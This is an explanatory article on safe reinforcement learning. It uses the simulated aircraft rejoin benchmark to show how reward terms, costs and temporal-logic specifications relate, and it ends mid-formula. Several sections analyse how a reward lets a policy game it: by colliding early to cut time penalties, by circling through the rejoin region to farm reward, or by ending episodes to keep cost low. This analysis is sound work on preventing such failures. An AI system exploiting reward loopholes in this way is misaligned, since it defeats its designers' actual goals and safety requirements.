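# Testing Reinforcement Learning Policies Against Safety Specifications Outside Their Training Reward

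## Rewards, costs and specifications

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Engineers have used it to play Go, control robots and, in simulation, fly aircraft. People who rely on such an agent usually have requirements that the reward only partly expresses, such as that a robot never hits anyone or that an aircraft keeps its distance from other aircraft. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to state such requirements, train agents to meet them, and test whether the agents do.

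In the aircraft rejoin task, for example, the agent flies a simulated wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft. It has to enter and stay in the rejoin region, a zone at a fixed position relative to the lead. A natural requirement is that the wingman never come within 150 feet of the lead. If a trained agent has kept that distance on every test flight, how much weight that record deserves depends on whether and how the 150-foot rule was used in its training.

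### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for the wingman, the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft) and picks an action, such as a turn or a change of speed. Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, and is usually a neural network. After the action, the surroundings move to a new state, which depends partly on chance, and the agent receives a number called the training reward, $r_t$. This repeats until the episode ends because the task is over, time has run out or something has gone wrong. A run, written $\tau$, is the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode.

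The return of a run of $T$ steps is the sum of its rewards:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a final reward of 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$: it is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours haste. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is the plain sum. Because chance enters into every run, training aims at the average over all the runs that a policy could produce, the expected return:

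$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\,[\,G(\tau)\,]$$

In practice one estimates $J(\pi)$ by flying a number of episodes and taking the mean.

A policy-gradient method runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, uses their rewards to estimate which small change to the network's weights would raise the expected return, and makes that change. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as one of the most direct ways to optimise the objective. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) also clips each update so that no single batch can move the policy far from the one that collected the data. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) credits the clipping with stable improvement in practice.

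Nothing in this procedure refers to safety. In plain PPO, a requirement can shape the policy only through the reward or the simulator's rules, such as when an episode ends.

### A specification is a set of runs

A return is a number to maximize, while a specification is a precise requirement that a run either satisfies or violates. Formally, a specification is the set of acceptable runs among all possible runs. For example, *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety property as the set of runs in which every state belongs to a chosen set of states.

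The usual notation comes from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. Two operators and one combination of them cover the rejoin task:

- $\Box$, "always". $\Box(\text{distance} \geq 150\text{ ft})$ holds if the wingman is at least 150 feet from the lead at every step.
- $\Diamond$, "eventually". $\Diamond(\text{in region})$ holds if the wingman is inside the rejoin region at some step, even if it then flies straight out again.
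- $\Diamond\Box$, "eventually always". $\Diamond\Box(\text{in region})$ holds if from some step onward the wingman is in the region and never leaves.

Some authors write G for $\Box$ and F for $\Diamond$. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) uses "eventually always" ($\Diamond\Box$) for the textbook exercise of swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there, which has the same form as a rejoin. The order of the symbols matters, because a wingman that keeps leaving the region and returning forever would also satisfy $\Box\Diamond(\text{in region})$.

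Temporal logic was developed for runs that never end, but flights do end. "Always" and "eventually" still work well enough on finite runs. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) applies both to finite episodes on a grid with bomb cells, where the agent must avoid the bombs throughout or, in a harder version, avoid them and also reach a goal. "Eventually always" becomes too weak, because at the last step of an episode "always" covers only that step. A wingman that happens to be crossing the region when the episode ends satisfies the formula, so a test of formation-keeping has to specify a duration, such as twenty unbroken seconds.

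The 150-foot rule is a safety specification, which requires that something bad never happens. Reaching the region is a liveness requirement, which means that something good must eventually happen. The two differ in when a violation can be detected. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) defines a safety formula as one for which every violating run contains a point after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. Once the wingman has been at 140 feet, the flight has failed, whatever it does next. A wingman that has not reached the region after one minute may still reach it in the second, so it has failed only if a time limit has passed.

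A policy can also satisfy a safety requirement by abandoning its task, as when a wingman stays at least 150 feet from other aircraft by turning round and flying home. Something similar happens in benchmarks. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports results on a task in which a simple robot must move to a series of goals among hazards. Constrained Policy Optimization, an established method, completed 86% of episodes without a violation but had an average return of −1.5, compared with 68% and 2.4 for the paper's own method. A sensible test therefore requires the policy both to stay safe and to do its task, as in $\Box(\text{distance} \geq 150\text{ ft}) \wedge \Diamond(\text{in region})$, where $\wedge$ means "and".

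### Ten flights, scored three ways

Many benchmarks measure safety by a cost instead of a specification. The cost is a signal separate from the reward, and in its simplest form it is 1 at each step where something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Ray, Achiam and Amodei built the widely used suite Safety Gym this way in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises return while keeping its expected cost within a budget. A third quantity, the violation rate, is the share of episodes that break the specification at least once.

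These measures can disagree. Suppose two policies fly from the same ten starting positions. Policy A completes nine flights without a violation, with a return of 90 each. On the tenth, it settles at 140 feet and takes 30 steps to correct the error, for a return of 80. Policy B completes five flights without a violation, with a return of 95 each. On each of the other five, it comes within 150 feet for two steps and has a return of 93.

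| | Policy A | Policy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 89 | 94 | B |
| Average cost (unsafe steps per flight) | 3.0 | 1.0 | B |
| Violation rate | 10% | 50% | A |

With a budget of 2 unsafe steps per flight, B passes and A fails. One of the ranking rules that Ray and colleagues follow places all agents that exceed their budget below those that stay within it, so B would rank above A even though B breaks the 150-foot rule on every other flight.

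Either verdict can be right, depending on how the harm occurs. Average cost is the better measure if harm builds up with time spent too close, as wear does on a machine, while the violation rate is better if a single approach may end in a collision. Wagner and colleagues make this distinction between soft and hard constraints. For hard constraints, they propose a combined score that sets the return of any violating episode to zero. A would score 81 and B would score 47.5 on this measure.

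The same reversal appears in their results on Car Circle, a driving task. Three methods that adjust the penalty on cost during training had average costs of 18, 22 and 27 and violation rates of 19%, 14% and 9%, respectively, so the method with the lowest cost broke the rule most often. The standard deviations of the costs (33, 37 and 55) are larger than the averages, so the order of these methods may be due to chance, but such a reversal can still appear in an ordinary results table.

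Cost and violation rate are tied together at one end of the scale. When each unsafe step costs 1, every violating run costs at least 1, so the violation rate can never exceed the average cost. An expected cost of 0.01 therefore guarantees at most one bad flight in a hundred, and an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. Above 1 the inequality is empty, and a common budget in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, is 25. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is explicit that a limit on expected cost does not bind every single run. A designer who wants to limit the violation rate can do so directly. Among the kinds of constraint that Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list is a probabilistic one,

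$$P\Big(\sum_t c_t \leq b\Big) \geq \eta,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. Setting $b = 0$ and $\eta = 0.99$ caps the violation rate at 1%.

Average cost can also be misleading when an unsafe event can end the episode. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that an agent may then learn to end episodes early, which keeps its cost small. For example, a wingman that hits the lead after two steps inside 150 feet has a cost of only 2.

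### Implied, traded off or absent

A tested specification can relate to the policy's training reward in three ways, and a good score means something different in each.

The reward may imply the specification. For example, if the wingman earns 1 for each step inside the rejoin region and nothing otherwise, a flight can have a positive return only if it satisfies $\Diamond(\text{in region})$. Testing that specification checks whether training worked, and we would expect a successful policy to score well.

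More often the reward trades the requirement off against other goals. Zeitler and colleagues describe the usual practice using the example of a fleet of autonomous wingmen. Designers combine closeness to the leader, safe separation and fuel use in one weighted sum, and find the weights by laborious tuning. Each weighted part is a reward term, and the weights determine how much reward a policy loses by breaking the rule. Suppose a successful rejoin has a return of 100, a collision −900, and holding off at a safe distance 0. A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise collides has a higher expected return than holding off whenever $100p - 900(1-p) > 0$, that is, when $p$ is above 0.9. This reward therefore favours attempting the rejoin whenever the collision risk is below 10%, including at risks few pilots would accept.

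In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this kind of arithmetic on nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. Under such a reward, a policy can earn a high return while crashing often, and a good safety score depends on a particular set of weights that may change in the next round of tuning.

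Raising the penalty for bad states does not always produce the policy most likely to satisfy the specification. In an example from Littman and colleagues, an agent must reach a goal worth 1 without entering a bad state, and it has two routes. The first always passes through one bad state. The second avoids bad states unless the agent slips into one, which happens with probability $p$, and then it stays there forever. The second route is therefore the better choice under the specification. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a penalty of $r$ per bad step, the first route has an expected return of $0.8 - r$ and the second $0.8(1-p) - 5pr$, because a penalty repeated forever adds up to $5r$. The second has the higher return only if $r(1-5p) > 0.8p$. For $p = 0.1$, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. For $p = 0.3$, the left side is negative and no penalty is large enough. The mismatch arises because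 every bad step lowers the reward, although the first one already violates the specification. Littman and colleagues remedy this by adding a memory, so that only the first bad step incurs a penalty.

Finally, the requirement may be absent from the reward. Knox and colleagues describe a car that is rewarded for progress but not for comfort, and learns to accelerate and brake hard. A policy may still meet the missing requirement, for example if the quickest path to the rejoin region happens to stay well clear of the lead. Its good score is then a by-product of the task and may vanish when the starting positions change. If the requirement is also absent from the training constraints, it is a withheld specification.

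A list of reward terms does not always show which relation holds between the reward and the specification. If the simulator ends the episode at a collision, the wingman loses any reward it would have received afterwards, which acts as a penalty even though no listed term penalizes collisions. If every remaining step would have brought a time penalty, ending early acts as a bonus because the wingman avoids those penalties.

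Researchers disagree about what to do with all this, and five views stand out:

- A well-built reward can carry the safety requirement, so the remedy for an unsafe policy is a better reward.
- Safety needs a cost signal of its own, because, as Ray and colleagues argue, designers cannot work out beforehand which penalty will produce the level of safety they want.
- Testers must keep the requirement they test out of training, or the score will show only that the agent learned what it practised.
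- Engineers have to prove the requirement of the trained policy, since test flights can only ever sample the situations it will meet.
- A monitor should enforce safety while the policy runs, by replacing unsafe actions before they take effect, and Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a monitor which steps in only when it must need not lower the return that the best safe policy could reach.

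## The aircraft rejoin task and the parts of its reward

The rejoin task is one of the Aerospace SafeRL benchmarks, a set of simulated flying and spaceflight tasks from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (Ravaioli, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) introduces them. Researchers in other areas compare learning methods on shared simulators, often called gyms, such as a collection of Atari games. Without a shared simulator, a small difference in the rewards or available actions can make one method's task much easier than another's. Aerospace had no standard set of gyms, and many existing gyms included neither safety constraints nor run time assurance, a monitor that steps in when the agent breaks a safety constraint or is about to. Ravaioli and colleagues supplied both, along with baseline solutions and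 standard evaluation metrics.

Later AFRL work supports the point about actions. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that choose their thrust from a few fixed values with agents that can choose any thrust within a range. Fixed values worked best for inspecting a satellite, which takes only occasional orbit corrections, while the continuous range worked best for docking, which takes frequent fine adjustments.

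### The tasks and their configuration files

In the 2D rejoin task, the agent controls the wingman's throttle and heading. The 3D version adds control of the flight angle (climbing or descending) and roll, and its controls can be continuous or discrete.

In the docking tasks the agent flies a "deputy" spacecraft up to a "chief" while both orbit the Earth. It must come within a set docking distance, and its speed relative to the chief must be safe when it does. The simulator measures position from the chief, with $x$ pointing away from the Earth, $y$ along the chief's direction of travel and $z$ at right angles to the orbit. The deputy then moves according to the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation that holds when the two spacecraft are close together:

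$$\ddot x = 3n^2x + 2n\dot y + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot y = -2n\dot x + \frac{F_y}{m}, \qquad \ddot z = -n^2 z + \frac{F_z}{m}$$

Here $n$ is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth, $m$ is the deputy's mass and $F$ is the thrust. With its thrusters off, a deputy at rest directly behind the chief stays there, because every term on the right is zero. But a deputy at rest above the chief drifts away, so the agent has to learn when to use its thrusters.

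The 2D docking task has thrusters of 1 newton along $x$ and $y$, and the 3D task adds a pair along $z$. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues describe another version, in which the spacecraft can thrust along only one axis of its body and must turn itself with a spinning wheel. The docking benchmarks also have a speed limit, which can take the form $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert \leq v_0 + kd$, where $d$ is the distance to the chief. The deputy then has to slow down throughout its approach, whereas the wingman's separation rule matters only near the lead.

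The developers noted in the code repository that 3D docking "does not currently train to successful completion". The equations of motion do not obviously explain this, since motion in $z$ is independent of motion in $x$ and $y$. However, the agent must bring three distances and three speeds within limits at the same time, so early in training it succeeds by chance much less often than in 2D. AFRL researchers and a university partner later used PPO to plan 3D docking trajectories under limits on thrust and line of sight, so the failure was probably due to the original set-up rather than a limit of the method.

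A configuration file defines each task. It lists the simulated objects, what the agent observes and the reward terms, and it can also hold the learning algorithm's settings. Researchers can make a new experiment by editing this file, and a new kind of reward term takes only a short piece of Python code. Two teams can therefore both report results "on the rejoin task" after training on different rewards, so readers need the configuration file to interpret the scores.

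### How the wingman moves

The 2D task uses the Dubins model, named after the mathematician Lester Dubins, who studied the shortest paths of a vehicle that cannot turn more sharply than a given radius. With position $(x, y)$, heading $\psi$ and speed $v$, the standard equations for an aircraft that can also change speed are

$$\dot x = v\cos\psi, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = \omega, \qquad \dot v = a.$$

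The controls set the turn rate $\omega$ and the acceleration $a$. The model leaves out wind, banking and altitude, but the aircraft can still move only in the direction it is pointing, which makes rejoining hard. It cannot hover or slide sideways into place, and its tightest turn has radius $v/\omega_{\max}$.

The rejoin region moves and turns with the lead. If its centre is a distance $f$ ahead of the lead and $l$ to the left (negative values mean behind and to the right), its position on the map is

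$$x_R = x_L + f\cos\psi_L - l\sin\psi_L, \qquad y_R = y_L + f\sin\psi_L + l\cos\psi_L,$$

where the subscript $L$ marks the lead. Setting $f=-d$ and $l=0$ gives a point a distance $d$ straight behind the lead. In an aircraft-following scenario in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the backup controller steers for exactly this point when the main controller threatens to cause a collision. A formation can also be a range of angles. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a lead aircraft flying in a circle and a chase aircraft that must stay between 30 and 45 degrees from it, measured in the lead's frame. By itself an angle leaves the distance open, while a region fixes both.

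While the lead flies straight, the wingman keeps its place by matching the lead's speed and heading. Entering the region is easier than staying there, because the wingman must fly faster than the lead to catch up and then lose the extra speed. If it closes at 50 feet per second and can slow down by 10 feet per second each second, it gains $50^2/(2 \times 10) = 125$ feet on the lead while slowing to match its speed. If it brakes too late, it flies out of the front of a small region.

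The task is harder when the lead is turning. If the lead turns left at rate $\omega_L$, the centre of the region moves at $v_L - \omega_L l$ in the lead's forward direction and $\omega_L f$ in its sideways direction. If the region is 500 feet to the lead's right and the lead turns left at 3 degrees per second, the wingman is on the outside of the turn and must fly about 26 feet per second faster than the lead to hold its place.

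### What the network receives and produces

*PREMAP* (2024), which presents a method for finding which inputs lead a network to a given output, describes one network for this task. Its eight inputs are the position (two numbers), heading and speed of each aircraft. It has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and eight outputs. The first four outputs score four rudder settings, and the other four score four throttle settings. At each step the controller applies the highest-scoring rudder setting and the highest-scoring throttle setting, so the wingman has 16 possible combinations.

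The network is small, with about 70,000 adjustable weights, which is one reason researchers who want to prove properties of trained policies have used it as a test case. Because the policy picks the action with the highest score, a tiny change in the inputs can switch the wingman from one turn setting to another when two scores are nearly equal.

None of the eight inputs measures time, so the network cannot determine how long the flight has lasted or how long the wingman has been in the region, although the reward depends on both.

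### The reward terms

An episode can end in four ways. The wingman succeeds if it stays in the rejoin region for the required time. It fails if it collides with the lead, strays too far away, or runs out of time. Coming within a set radius of the lead, such as 150 feet, counts as a collision.

The reward has a term for each of these endings and three that apply during the episode. The weights are in the default configuration file but not in the repository's overview, so the table uses symbols for them, each standing for a positive number.

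| Reward term | When the wingman receives it | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, $w_p$ | At each step, for each foot closer to the region (negative if it falls back) | Flying towards the region |
| Time in region, $w_r$ | At each step inside the region | Entering and staying |
| Elapsed time, $-w_t$ | At every step | Finishing quickly |
| Success, $+S$ | Once, at the end | Holding position for the required time |
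| Collision, $-C$ | Once, at the end | Staying outside the collision radius |
| Distance, $-D$ | Once, at the end | Not flying away |
| Timeout, $-L$ | Once, at the end | Rejoining before the time limit |

Most of these terms exist to make learning possible. With only the success bonus, a new policy that turns and accelerates at random would almost never rejoin, so PPO would have almost no successful flights to learn from. The progress term gives PPO a reward it can improve from the first episode. The docking reward is also a sum of components, which Hamilton (2022) tabulates for the 2D and 3D tasks in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), which trained agents on docking with and without a safety monitor, lists among its main findings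 that a well-defined reward function is "imperative" for success.

Added up over a flight of $T$ steps, without discounting, the terms give a return of

$$G = w_p(d_0 - d_T) + w_r N - w_t T + E.$$

Here $d_0$ and $d_T$ are the distances to the region at the start and the end, $N$ is the number of steps inside it, and $E$ is whichever of $S$, $-C$, $-D$ and $-L$ applies. Only the first and last distances appear in the progress part because the intermediate distances cancel, so a wingman that flies 100 feet closer and then 100 feet away again earns no net progress reward. Reward shaping theory covers the conditions under which extra terms like these leave the best policy unchanged.

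### What the terms favour in combination

Each term looks sensible alone, but the sum can favour behaviour that no designer wanted. Consider a policy that cannot yet rejoin. It could fly alongside at a safe distance until the time limit $T_{\max}$, or it could hit the lead at an earlier step $T_c$. If neither flight enters the region, the collision has the higher return when

$$C < L + w_t(T_{\max} - T_c) + w_p(d_{\text{hold}} - d_{\text{crash}}),$$

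where the last two symbols are the distances to the region at the end of each flight. Suppose the designer sets the same penalty for every kind of failure, so that $C = L$. The collision then wins whenever it happens no farther from the region than the place where the wingman would have waited, because it cuts short the penalty for elapsed time. Flying away is worse still, since the wingman loses reward for all the ground it gives up. Equal penalties therefore make hitting the lead the cheapest way to fail.

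Discounting lowers the collision penalty needed to make waiting better than an immediate collision. Suppose that 1,000 steps remain, and ignore progress. Without discounting, colliding immediately is better if $C < 1000w_t + L$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the remaining time penalties add up to only about $100w_t$, and the timeout is so distant that its penalty almost vanishes. Waiting is then better if $C$ is even a little more than $100w_t$. Anyone with the configuration file can check this before training starts.

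Time in the region creates a different temptation. Suppose the wingman repeatedly flies through the region, spending $k$ steps inside and $m$ steps outside on each circuit. Progress cancels over a full circuit, so each one adds $kw_r - (k+m)w_t$ to the return. This is positive if

$$\frac{w_r}{w_t} > 1 + \frac{m}{k}.$$

If the wingman spends as long outside the region as inside, for instance, circling adds reward whenever the reward for a step in the region is more than twice the penalty for each time step. A policy could do this without a clock, by flying too fast to stay in the region. For a proper rejoin to earn more than circling, the success bonus has to exceed what the wingman could collect by circling until the time limit. A designer can also remove the incentive to circle by taking back the accumulated region reward whenever the wingman leaves.

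Because the episode ends at a collision, an agent can be penalised only for its first bad step. Littman and colleagues needed a memory to ensure this. Ending the episode also removes the disagreement between average cost and violation rate, at least for this one distance. If each step inside the collision radius has a cost of 1, every flight has a total cost of either 0 or 1, so the average cost equals the violation rate.

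The success rate also puts an upper limit on the collision rate. A successful flight cannot have included a collision, so if 95% of test flights succeed, at most 5% collided. The other 5% could be anything from all collisions to all harmless timeouts, so a tester who cares about safety should report each kind of failure separately.

### The task as specifications

The rejoin task can be specified as separate requirements, which the reward encodes fully, partly, or not at all. The reward fully encodes a requirement if the wingman earns the success bonus as soon as it meets the requirement and can't earn the bonus otherwise. It partly encodes a requirement if breaking it lowers the reward by an amount that other terms can outweigh. It doesn't encode a requirement if breaking it changes neither the reward nor when the episode ends. In the table, $D_L$ is the distance between the aircraft, and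 $\Box_K$ means "for $K$ steps in a row", where $K$ is the number of steps the simulator requires the wingman to stay in the region.

| Requirement | Specification | Encoded in the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the region and stay for the required time | $\Diamond\Box_K(\text{in region})$ | Fully |
| Never enter the collision radius | $\Box(D_L \geq 150\text{ ft})$ | Partly |
| Never stray beyond the distance limit | $\Box(D_L \leq D_{\max})$ | Partly |
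| Keep a wider margin | $\Box(D_L \geq 300\text{ ft})$ | Not at all |
| Stay in formation after the required time | $\Diamond\Box(\text{in region})$ | Not at all |
| Fly smoothly | A limit on changes of control | Not at all |

"Fully" in the first row describes the success bonus. The other terms can still pull against it, as the circling wingman does.

The 150-foot rule is in the second row only because the collision radius is also 150 feet. If the radius were 100 feet, no reward term would distinguish a flight that passed at 120 feet from one that stayed 400 feet away, and the 150-foot rule would be a withheld specification.

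The 300-foot rule can conflict with the reward. If part of the rejoin region lies within 300 feet of the lead, the wingman earns reward for every step it spends in that part, even though it is breaking the rule. A tester who chooses a withheld specification should first check that the task can be done without violating it. Otherwise a poor score reflects the choice of specification rather than the policy.

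The fifth row comes from the way training episodes end. A policy that holds formation for exactly the required time and then veers off earns the full bonus, because the episode ends before it veers off. Such a policy is not especially likely, since a network without a clock cannot time a departure to that moment. But a wingman drifting slowly through the region might meet the time requirement and then leave. A test of formation-keeping should continue the flight past the point where training would have ended it.

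Real formation flying has requirements well beyond those in the table. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a hazard analysis for a proposed flight test of a rejoin network, includes criteria for staying out of the lead's jet wash and for the separation between one aircraft's tail and the other's nose. A region to one side of the lead would keep the wingman out of the jet wash at the end of a flight, but nothing in the reward stops the wingman from crossing behind the lead on the way there.

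### LEAD, a formation task with one reward term

A wingman can learn to fly in formation with one reward term instead of seven, as Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*. They work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and want to replace the predictable computer-controlled aircraft that fighter pilots meet in simulators. In their experiment, the lead aircraft flies straight at a constant altitude, and the wingman must reach and keep a formation point fixed relative to it. Every second, the policy chooses a course and a speed, and an autopilot carries them out.

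The reward at each step is a bell-shaped function of the wingman's distance $d_w$ from the formation point, in metres:

$$r = e^{-a d_w^2}, \qquad a = 5 \times 10^{-7}\text{ m}^{-2}$$

The reward is 1 at the point itself, 0.97 at 250 metres, 0.61 at one kilometre and 0.14 at two. Closing the last 250 metres raises it by only 0.03, so it only weakly encourages precise flying. At five kilometres the reward is about four millionths, which gives the policy almost nothing to learn from, whereas a progress term gives the same reward for each foot gained at any distance. The discount factor, which an automatic search set to 0.9467, makes learning from far away even harder, because a reward one minute away counts for about 4% of an immediate one.

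About half of the training runs produced a working agent, and the others seemed to have learned nothing. Strand and colleagues suspect that chance differences, such as the network's starting weights, explain the split. They suggest a flatter reward function or closer starting positions to shorten the period in which the wingman receives almost no reward. In the successful run they report, the reward stopped improving after 1,290 hours of simulated flight, which took a little over four hours to compute.

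They then tested that policy on 9,000 ten-minute flights from random starting positions. The wingman came within 250 metres of the formation point in 7,597 of them, or 84%. A wingman that passed within 250 metres and flew on would also count, so this measures "eventually" ($\Diamond$) rather than "eventually always" ($\Diamond\Box$). The figure also describes only one trained policy, and someone who repeated the training once would have about an even chance of getting an agent that could not do the task at all.

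This experiment does not take separation from the lead into account. No reward term depends on it, and an episode ends only after six minutes or when the wingman has earned practically no reward for three minutes, so a simulated wingman could fly straight through the lead and the episode would continue. The policy also could not have learned to avoid this, because it cannot tell where the lead is. It observes four numbers: the course and speed of the formation point, and the bearing and distance to it. The formation point can be on any side of the lead and at various distances from it.

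The wingman did keep formation most of the time when the lead made several turns, which the lead never did in training. Strand and colleagues judged this by watching flights and give no rate. The result is still plausible, because a turn by the lead changes the course and speed of the formation point, and the policy observes both.

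## The view that a well-built reward can carry the safety requirement

The argument for this view is that training raises expected return, so if the policy with the highest expected return is also safe, better training brings the agent closer to it. The designer then needs neither a second signal nor a special algorithm. When a policy misbehaves, the designer can often trace the fault to a reward term and correct it with simple arithmetic. For the requirement that the agent never enter an unsafe state, there is a proof that a suitable reward exists.

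The view also fits the usual advice on reward design. Knox and colleagues quote two standard textbooks that tell designers to reward the outcomes they want and let the agent work out how to achieve them. By that advice, a collision belongs in the reward because it is an outcome.

### Setting the size of a penalty

Written as a formula, the weighted sum of reward terms is

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

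where each $f_i$ measures one thing, such as progress or elapsed time, and $w_i$ is its weight. Terminal bonuses and penalties apply once, when the episode ends. The weights work as exchange rates, because they fix how many seconds of flight are worth one collision.

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows what this means for safety. Success pays 1, a crash costs $C$, and each second costs 0.01. A 40-second route ends in a crash 2% of the time, and a 70-second route never does. Their expected returns are

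$$0.98 - 0.02C - 0.40 = 0.58 - 0.02C \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.70 = 0.30.$$

With $C = 1$ the risky route earns 0.56 and wins easily. It keeps winning until $C$ exceeds 14.

The necessary penalty $C$ depends on how rare the crash is. The fast route saves time worth 0.30, but with probability $p$ it ends in a crash, which forfeits the bonus and incurs the penalty. The safe route therefore has a higher expected reward only if $C > 0.30/p - 1$. This threshold is 149 for a crash probability of 0.2% and 1,499 for 0.02%, so the designer has to choose $C$ without knowing how risky the routes the agent discovers will be.

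A very large penalty can also stop the agent from learning the task. Suppose a wingman can wait at a safe distance until a 100-second time limit, for a return of −1. With $C = 14$, a 40-second attempt has a higher expected return than waiting only if it succeeds more than 89% of the time. A half-trained policy that succeeds less often gets a higher return by waiting, so training may get stuck at that behavior. Knox and colleagues discuss this objection and suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

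They also ran the calculation in reverse on the nine driving rewards described earlier, to find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same return. Under all nine, driving still had the higher return at 2,000 times a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. Anyone who thinks a reward can carry the safety requirement would say these weights were badly chosen, which a short calculation could have shown before training.

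### Potential-based shaping

Designers also add terms to guide learning, like the progress term in the rejoin reward. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 driving publications they reviewed. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. None of the eight publications they studied closely, out of those 13, distinguished the shaping terms from the reward for the task itself.

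In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

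The potentials in between cancel, like the intermediate distances in the rejoin return. If the run never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their order. The same holds from any later state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the shaped value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards as $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in that state, so the best action does not change.

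*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem's converse, that no other extra reward for transitions preserves the best policy in every task, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it.

When episodes end, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ no longer vanishes, so designers usually set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains, the best policy can change. The progress term in the rejoin reward is an example. Without discounting, it is the shaping reward for $\Phi = -w_p d$, where $d$ is the distance to the region, but its final potentials are not zero, so hitting the lead near the region could earn more than waiting farther away. With final potentials of zero, the last step would add $w_p$ times the remaining distance, and every flight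 from the same starting point would get the same total from shaping.

This correction makes learning harder because, if only the goal gives a reward, all flights that miss it get the same return, however close they came. For this reason, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* keeps non-zero final potentials, giving up the guarantee for faster learning.

The guarantee holds even for a poor potential, which can slow training but cannot change which policy is best. A designer can therefore take the potential from an unreliable source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets it from an AI model that handles both images and text. Extensions of the theorem need more care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a 2015 method for converting any reward into a potential was found,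 seven years later, to be able to change the best policy.

Shaping also preserves the faults of the reward it is added to. In the example with $C = 1$, the risky route remains the best under any potential.

### A penalty that makes the best policy safe

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues proved in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that some penalty is always large enough, provided that perfect safety is possible. Zeitler and colleagues restate the theorem for tasks that involve chance. The theorem applies to a task with finitely many states, a reward with a discount factor below 1, and a set of safe states. If at least one policy stays in the safe states with probability 1, the reward can be modified so that its maximum expected return equals the highest that any such policy can achieve under the original reward. A policy that is safe with probability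 1 and uses neither memory nor randomness reaches this maximum.

The construction is simple. The designer makes sure that no ordinary reward is negative, leaves the rewards in safe states alone, and replaces the reward in every unsafe state by

$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)},$$

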